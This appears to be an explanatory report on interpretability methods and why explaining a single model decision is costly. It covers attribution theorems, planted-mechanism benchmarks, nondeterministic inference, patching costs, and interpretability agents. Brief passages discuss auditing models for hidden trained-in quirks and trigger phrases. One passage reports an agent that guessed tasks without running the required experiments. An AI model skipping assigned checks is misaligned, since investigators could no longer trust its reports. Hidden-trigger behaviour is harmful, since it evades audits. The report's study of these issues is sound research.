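The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but seldom said that one caused the other. For the tool that writes free-form descriptions, a judge model found an explicit causal statement in only 0.6% of the cases in which the edit mattered. These tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers had trained a hidden quirk into a model. Success at finding an implanted behaviour may therefore not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. The study covers tools that read activations, and nobody seems to have tested an explanation based on weights in the same way.

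### When attribution scores can't predict

Feature attribution methods give each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. It is tempting to read a positive score as a prediction that more of that feature would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference is unreliable for any method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores φⱼ always add up to the difference between the output and the average output on some baseline inputs:

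Σ φⱼ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

An attribution method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the best-known methods, have both properties.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, with some of the baseline lying outside the narrow range of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes models that behave in any given way inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. The class of ordinary neural networks satisfies this assumption.

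Suppose someone uses the score to decide whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability of recognizing a falling model, and specificity the lowest probability of recognizing a rising one, over all the models allowed. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the score can guarantee better results than guessing.

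Two models with one feature each show why. Suppose the feature's baseline is 0 and its current value is 1. The first model is f(x) = x. The second is f(x) = 1.5x up to 0.8 and f(x) = 2 − x after that. Both give 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current value, so completeness forces the score to be 1 for both. But increasing x to 1.1 raises the first model's output to 1.1 and lowers the second's to 0.9. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it depends on how the model behaves far from the current value.

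The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that these methods are wrong about every model. But when Bilodeau and colleagues tested SHAP and Integrated Gradients on networks trained on real data, both performed close to random guessing. The plain gradient is reliable for very small changes to the input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again, as Karvonen and colleagues did.

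### Planting a mechanism

Nobody knows the true explanation of an ordinary model's decision, so researchers can test a method by training a model to use a known mechanism and checking whether the method finds it. *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes such a model. On that model, each method's score is the probability that it ranks a connection in the known mechanism above one outside it, so guessing scores about 0.5.

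The best method scored 0.81. Edge activation patching, which measures the effect of each connection separately, scored only 0.28, even though it was slightly better than every other method at finding a faithful circuit for the same task in GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have had too few examples, or that measuring effects one at a time may have given misleading results. Either way, a good score on an ordinary model didn't mean that the method could recover a known mechanism.

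Planting a known mechanism can also support a negative result. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use two different mechanisms depending on a cue, and used ablation to confirm that six of them did. Their tests detected the difference in these six, which makes their finding of no such difference in the Pythia models more credible.

Another useful check is to run the method on a network that has no mechanism to find. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines methods that match the steps of a proposed algorithm to a network's activations. If the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, then under mild conditions any algorithm matches any network perfectly. In experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random, untrained weights. If an explanation fits an untrained network equally well, its fit is not evidence of what training produced.

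Even recovering a planted mechanism is a limited test. Planted mechanisms are often cleaner than those that develop on their own, and success validates the method in general but doesn't confirm its explanation of a particular decision in another model.

### What a benchmark score measures

The rest of the circuit part of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark uses four ordinary models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four types of task: the "Mary" sentences, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice questions. Each input has a partner with a different answer, such as the same sentence with other names. To test a circuit, the benchmark replaces everything outside it with activations from the partner input. If m is the logit difference between the original answer and the partner's answer, then

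faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing kept))

Faithfulness, like the share recovered in weight patching, is 1 when the circuit matches the whole model. The benchmark calculates it for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The main score, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. A second score, CMD, is the area between that curve and 1, so it also penalizes circuits with faithfulness above 1.

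The leading method is Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, introduced in September. It learns a score for every connection or component:

1. Pick a random number k.
2. Keep the k parts with the highest scores, and replace the others with activations from the partner input. During training the cut-off is gradual, so that gradients can pass through it.
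3. Adjust the scores to make the original answer more likely, and repeat with a new k.

This produces one ranking that should work for circuits of any size. On the benchmark's secret test set, its average CPR was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

A circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the circuits favoured the right answer far more strongly than the models did. CPR rewards this, although it was a reason for suspicion in the six-part account of "her". Arora and colleagues criticize CPR for this and because large circuits dominate the score, since circuits with less than 10% of the connections account for only a tenth of the range. Their alternative measure counts how often the circuit prefers the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. On that measure, their standard method is sometimes slightly behind Integrated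 Gradients, so the gap between 5.6 and 1.95 probably exaggerates the method's advantage for finding short explanations.

Arora and colleagues also argue that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to their method. Only the order of its scores matters, so the scores don't have to add up to anything. More importantly, the method is trained directly on its intended task, as Bilodeau and colleagues had called for. This seems right, but it only means that the theorem doesn't prove the method can fail. The method also learns which parts preserve a model's answers, whereas the theorem concerns how the output responds to a change in one input feature. Relying on rankings raises another problem, because *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated.

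A high benchmark score doesn't validate an explanation of one decision, because it can hide failures on single inputs, as the averages in weight patching can. Suppose a circuit's faithfulness is 2.2 on the princess sentence and −0.2 on the prince sentence. The average is 1, which would look perfect even on CMD. But if the logit difference m is 0 with nothing kept and 1 for the whole model, the circuit's m on the prince sentence is −0.2, so it chooses the wrong pronoun.

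Matryoshka Attribution also learns a single ranking for a whole task, while the parts that matter may vary between inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examines circuits for individual examples in five models. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs were similar across both examples and tasks, while circuits made of single neurons varied across both. An average over the task would either miss what is special about a decision or include neurons that the decision didn't use. The linear datamodeling score measures only the order of effects, so it can't validate an account of one decision either. To do that, an investigator has to run these tests on the input in question and on close variants of it.

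### Does an auditor need the weights?

Liu and Yang (2026) tested how much an auditor gains from seeing the weights in *Computation, not weight access*. They trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. Most networks had a planted relationship, such as a risk that rose only when two laboratory values were both high, and the rest had none. Liu and Yang asked GPT-6 Astra to describe what each network computed, giving it either the weights as text, a calculator that contained the weights, or a calculator that could only return the network's predictions.

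| What Astra had | Planted relationship found, 3,457 weights | Planted relationship found, 38,401 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights as text, no calculator | 4 of 6 runs | not tested |
| Calculator with the weights | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Calculator with predictions only | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

With either calculator, Astra also estimated the strength of the relationships accurately, and it never reported a planted relationship in a network that had none. Without a calculator, it did well on networks of 353 weights but became unreliable as the networks grew. It wrote that it could not do the calculations it had planned, and it used the gradient at one typical patient instead.

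Another network was trained on records that under-reported deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra found this group in all three runs with the weights and all three without them. A simple search program with access only to predictions also found the group in under a second, although it put the age limit at 70. Liu and Yang had designed the program knowing what kind of group to look for.

So being able to calculate improved these audits a lot, while access to the weights made no measurable difference. The result might change if queries were limited. Liu and Yang describe another study of small clinical networks in which an auditor with few queries and no calculator did worse than one that read the weights.

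It would probably change for language models too. The clinical networks had at most 20 inputs, so an auditor could explore their behaviour fairly thoroughly. Nobody can do that with all possible texts, and an auditor who relies on queries may never try the one phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour. Repairing a model also requires its weights. Astra managed the repairs only partly, and when it had the calculator, its best attempt was slightly worse than a short program's.

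The audits also tested only what a network computes. Queries are well suited to finding that out, but they can't show how the network computes it. Someone who could only query the invented network would soon learn that it answers "yes" when exactly one input is 1. But the circuit made of left-only and right-only gives the same four answers as the one made of count and overlap, so only someone who could look inside the network would discover that it contains both circuits.

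## Why does a single explanation take so much work?

A single explanation takes a lot of work because an investigator has to recreate the decision, search a huge number of possible causes, and work out what the causes mean. More computing power would shorten much of this work, but it would not recover a missing record of the original run, and the investigator would still have to choose which alternative to the decision the explanation should address.

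Suppose an insurer assesses claims with a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. For one claim, the model writes about 2,000 tokens of reasoning and ends with "refuse" rather than "approve". The customer wants to know why.

### Getting the same answer again

To reproduce the decision, the investigator first needs the exact weights, the numerical format they ran in, and the whole prompt, including any hidden instructions. They also need the sampling settings, the seed, and whatever the model's tools returned. If the model looked up a customer's file and someone has since corrected it, a rerun starts from a different input.

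Even with all of this, the reply may change. This can happen even at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely token instead of drawing one at random. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

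The differences come from rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the software may add numbers in a different order depending on the batch size. The same batch gives the same result every time, but a user can't control how many other people are sending requests. In a close case, the insurer's model could have written a different word because the server was busy.

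Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Over 90% of one reasoning model's answers to MATH-500 diverged at some point in BF16, a common 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format FP32.

Many of the diverging answers still reached the same result. Across the 12 combinations in BF16, the reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1 percentage point on MATH-500, but 9 points on a set of 30 harder problems.

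Rounding affects long replies more because one changed token changes the input for every later one. If rounding had a 0.1% chance of changing each token, a 2,000-token reply would stay the same only 14% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰⁰).

Yuan and colleagues give an example of a token that changed between two runs. In one, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The logit difference between the two words therefore fell from 0.125 to almost zero. BF16 can only represent numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so one rounding step in one logit would be enough to explain the change, and an investigator looking for the neuron that made the model choose "know" would be trying to explain a rounding error.

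Software can remove most of this variation. When Thinking Machines Lab made the order of the sums independent of batch size, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, the change raised the time for 1,000 short replies from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar tests of SGLang, a program for running models on servers. In its normal mode, SGLang gave up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials of one test, while its deterministic mode gave only one output in every test.

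Using FP32 throughout also works, but doubles memory use and running time. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues stored the weights in 16 bits and calculated in 32, which used 34% less memory than FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%.

These fixes make future decisions repeatable. But if the insurer wasn't using one when it made the original decision, switching to it now gives a stable answer that may differ from the original. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that different GPU models, drivers and software libraries can also change the low-level arithmetic.

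If the insurer kept the full reply, the investigator doesn't have to generate it again. They can feed the recorded text back in, stopping just before the last word, and compare the logits of "refuse" and "approve" at that point. Rounding will still move the logits slightly. The shift hardly matters if "refuse" leads by 3, but if it leads by 0.05, "approve" may come out ahead on a different GPU.

### Searching half a million neurons

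Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads and 458,752 MLP neurons. The insurer's model is a fine-tuned version of this model, so the investigator can use weight patching, which copies one component's weights at a time into the base model. Sun and colleagues timed weight patching on three high-end consumer graphics cards (RTX 4090s) and compared it with the first-order estimate from gradients.

| Model and components | Patching each one | Gradient estimate | Overlap of top-ranked components |
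|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, heads | 6 minutes | 4 seconds | 66% |
| 8B, heads | 18 minutes | 5 seconds | 68% |
| 13B, heads | 52 minutes | 16 seconds | 66% |
| 3B, neurons | 25 hours | 6 seconds | 80% |
| 8B, neurons | 5.6 days | 5 seconds | 53% |
| 13B, neurons | 20.4 days | 28 seconds | 49% |

The overlap is measured over the top 20 heads or the top 1,000 neurons. For neurons in the 13-billion-parameter model, patching took 1,766,161 seconds and the estimate took 28, so the estimate was about 63,000 times as fast. The estimate used 29% more memory than patching at its peak. The times presumably cover all the prompts in a task, so one short prompt would take less time.

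In the 8-billion-parameter model, patching takes about a second per neuron, so checking a shortlist of the estimate's top 1,000 neurons would take 18 minutes. But this would miss about 470 of the 1,000 neurons that matter most by exact patching, because they aren't on the shortlist. A shortlist of 10,000 would take three hours to check and would probably miss fewer.

All of this tests one component at a time, so it can miss changes that only have an effect together. Testing every pair of neurons in the model would take about 105 billion patches, or more than 3,000 years on the same cards. A set of n components has 2ⁿ subsets. At one second per subset, testing them all takes 12 days for 20 components and 34 years for 30. On a computer a thousand times as fast, a 12-day search would still cover only 30 components.

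### Training the model again

Llama's training data are secret, so an outsider can ask which data caused the refusal only for a more open model. Take one with 7 billion parameters, trained on 5 trillion tokens. Training needs roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to compute the gradients:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 2.1 × 10²³ operations

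A data-centre GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 146,000 hours, and a thousand such GPUs would take about six days. An 8-billion-parameter model would take a seventh longer.

That is for one run. The earlier example of a document with a small effect needed 1,800 runs with it and 1,800 without, or a tenth as many if runs with the same seed gave closely matching results with and without the document. The table compares this with fine-tuning the same model on 5 million tokens, repeated three times.

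| Number of runs | Full training, GPU-hours | Fine-tuning, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146,000 | 0.4 |
| 360 | 52.5 million | 158 |
| 3,600 | 525 million | 1,575 |

The 3,600 full training runs would take about seven months on 100,000 GPUs. Fine-tuning the model 3,600 times would take about 1% of the computing needed to train it once, though short runs tend to use GPUs less efficiently. The investigator can therefore run a proper experiment if the refusal began with the insurer's own fine-tuning, but almost certainly not if it began in pretraining.

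Retraining the model once without the text, using the original seed, is the direct test that takes the least compute, but it works only if the original run is exactly repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab notes that when FlashAttention, a standard program for computing attention, computes gradients, it can add numbers in whatever order the processor cores finish. A widely used version avoids this but does 40% more arithmetic. If the developer didn't use such a version, the same seed and data may produce a different model. The investigator would then have to train two new models, one with the text and one without, and comparing them would explain their own decisions better than the released model's.

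Estimating the effect of the training data without retraining can require a lot of storage. The gradient for one training text contains one number per weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number. If the 5 trillion tokens make up 5 billion documents, storing a gradient for each would take 70 exabytes, or 70 million one-terabyte drives.

Compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers, as random projection methods do, would reduce the storage needed to about 41 terabytes, which fits on a few large drives. Computing the gradients would still take about as much arithmetic as training the model once. Researchers could then reuse the stored gradients for many investigations, if the compression keeps the information each one needs.

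### From a list of parts to a reason

Before the insurer can turn a list of neurons into a reason to give its customer, someone has to find out what each neuron responds to and how they combine. *ADAG* (2026) describes this as an ad hoc process that takes extensive analysis by researchers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that each circuit took a few hours of human effort to understand, even on prompts of only tens of words, and that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation.

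Language models can now do part of this work. An attribution graph shows which of a model's internal features influenced which others as it produced one output. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) say that fully annotating one can take a researcher one to two hours, much of it spent sorting features into groups with similar meanings. They had GPT-5 mini do the sorting, which cost 3 to 6 cents for a graph of about 80 features and 61 cents for one of about 585.

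Given a description of a group and ten features, a language model picked out the one feature that belonged to the group 81% of the time for automatically made groups and 67% of the time for human-made groups of similar size. For 97 of 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the automatic groups included one for the unstated middle step (here, Texas). Suppressing that group's features made the right answer less likely, so the group's label referred to something the model being explained used.

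These were simple questions asked of a model with 2 billion parameters. On arithmetic, the groups were too coarse to show the known mechanism. The method also ignores where in the text each feature is active and how the features influence each other. Both would matter for explaining a reply that weighs several facts about a claim.

AI agents can go further by running their own experiments. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built an agent that observes a component, proposes what it does and tests the proposal by intervening. They gave it the ten components of a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Three people compared its explanations with roles the researchers had worked out by hand.

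| Model running the agent | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini often misidentified signals that accompanied the answer as causes of it. But it had written the best explanations, by a small margin, on the researchers' main benchmark of 84 small artificial circuits, so success on that benchmark was a poor guide to success in explaining a real model.

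The agents' first guesses usually fitted their observations, and most failures came when they tried to test those guesses. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code ran without errors. When the researchers gave Claude the same materials without the prescribed steps, it intervened on the model in only 15 of 31 cases. In four cases, it guessed the task from the examples without loading the model. Newer models probably write more reliable code, but an investigator would still need to check that an agent had run the decisive experiment.

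It is hard to say how much human work these agents save, because there are no reliable reference explanations to check theirs against. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested an agent on six circuits with published human explanations. It made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component, so a circuit of 64 heads would take about 900 calls. Its explanations matched the published ones fairly well, but so did those of a model that received a fixed set of results and answered in a single step.

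The agent's underlying model also seemed to have memorized at least one of the published circuits. Some of the published explanations were doubtful too. Researchers had labelled one head as attending to the previous token, but in 150 ordinary texts it attended most to that token only 42% of the time. Someone has to settle such disagreements before using human explanations to grade an agent.

### Two thousand choices in a row

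The insurer's model chose about 2,000 tokens before it wrote "refuse", and each became part of the input for the next. If each token's graph took one to two hours to annotate, a researcher would need one to two working years to annotate them all. At 61 cents per graph, annotating them would cost about $1,200, but someone would then have to connect 2,000 separate graphs.

The investigator would do better to find where the reply turned towards refusal. They could cut the recorded reply at every 20th token, generate 20 new endings from each cut, and count how many end in "refuse". Suppose half of the endings from token 600 do, but 95% of those from token 620 do, and between the two cuts the model wrote that the policy had lapsed. The investigator then probably needs to explain why the model wrote that statement, because the final word mostly follows from it.

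This takes about 2 million tokens. One GPU would generate them in about nine minutes at the speed Thinking Machines Lab measured for Qwen3-8B before its changes, though longer texts would slow generation down.

The effect of removing a neuron is also harder to interpret in a long reply. If the investigator removes it only at the last step, the recorded reasoning stays the same and may still lead to "refuse", even if the neuron helped to produce that reasoning. If they remove it from the start, the model may write a different argument, with no position that corresponds to the original position. Gradients don't solve this, because they can't pass through the discrete choice of a token in the usual way.

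The written reasoning may also leave out much of what the model computed. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. With such a model, the turning point in a decision may come before the model writes anything.

Many larger models are also harder to explain because they use different weights for different tokens. In these mixture-of-experts models, each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small part called the router sends each token to only a few of them. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses about 22 billion for any one token, and the next token may use different ones. Each layer has 128 experts and the router chooses 8 for each token, so there are about 1.4 trillion possible choices per layer.

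The router also makes first-order estimates less reliable. Suppose only one expert can be chosen, and the router scores expert A at 1.01 and expert B at 1.00. Lowering A's score by 0.02 sends the token to B, which may do something quite different. A rounding error could cause the same switch. The gradient at the original weights contains no information about B's output, because B never ran. The investigator has to force the router to choose B and run the model again to learn what B would have done.

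### What faster computers would leave undone

Many of these delays are due only to limited computing power. Researchers can patch each neuron independently, so a thousand times as many graphics cards would cut the 20 days for the 13-billion-parameter model to about half an hour. Cheaper computing would also make deterministic servers, repeated fine-tuning and eventually full retraining more affordable.

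Someone still has to choose what to compare the decision with. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example from a task in which a model must continue a sentence with a later year than the one it has just read. Researchers find the circuit for this task by comparing the original sentence with one that contains a different year. The circuit they find can change substantially depending on whether the replacement year ends in "01" or "00".

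Some newer methods trace a single run without a second sentence, so no one has to write one or choose an arbitrary year. But they don't show why the model gave this answer rather than a particular other one. In the insurer's case, someone still has to decide whether the customer is asking why the model didn't approve the claim or why it didn't ask for more documents, because computing can't show which question the customer meant.

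Faster computers can't restore missing records either. If the insurer didn't save what the model's tools returned, the investigator can test plausible versions of the customer's file but can't confirm which one the model saw. The investigator also can't confirm what was in training data that a developer keeps secret or has deleted.

The amount of work also depends on how much detail the explanation needs. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts, but over the past year has moved towards work that can be used in safety sooner, including finding the root causes of specific unwanted behaviours. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its context drove the decision. If the insurer's model refused the claim because it misread a renewal date, changing the date and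 rerunning the model might show this in minutes, but finding the weights responsible for the misreading could still take weeks.
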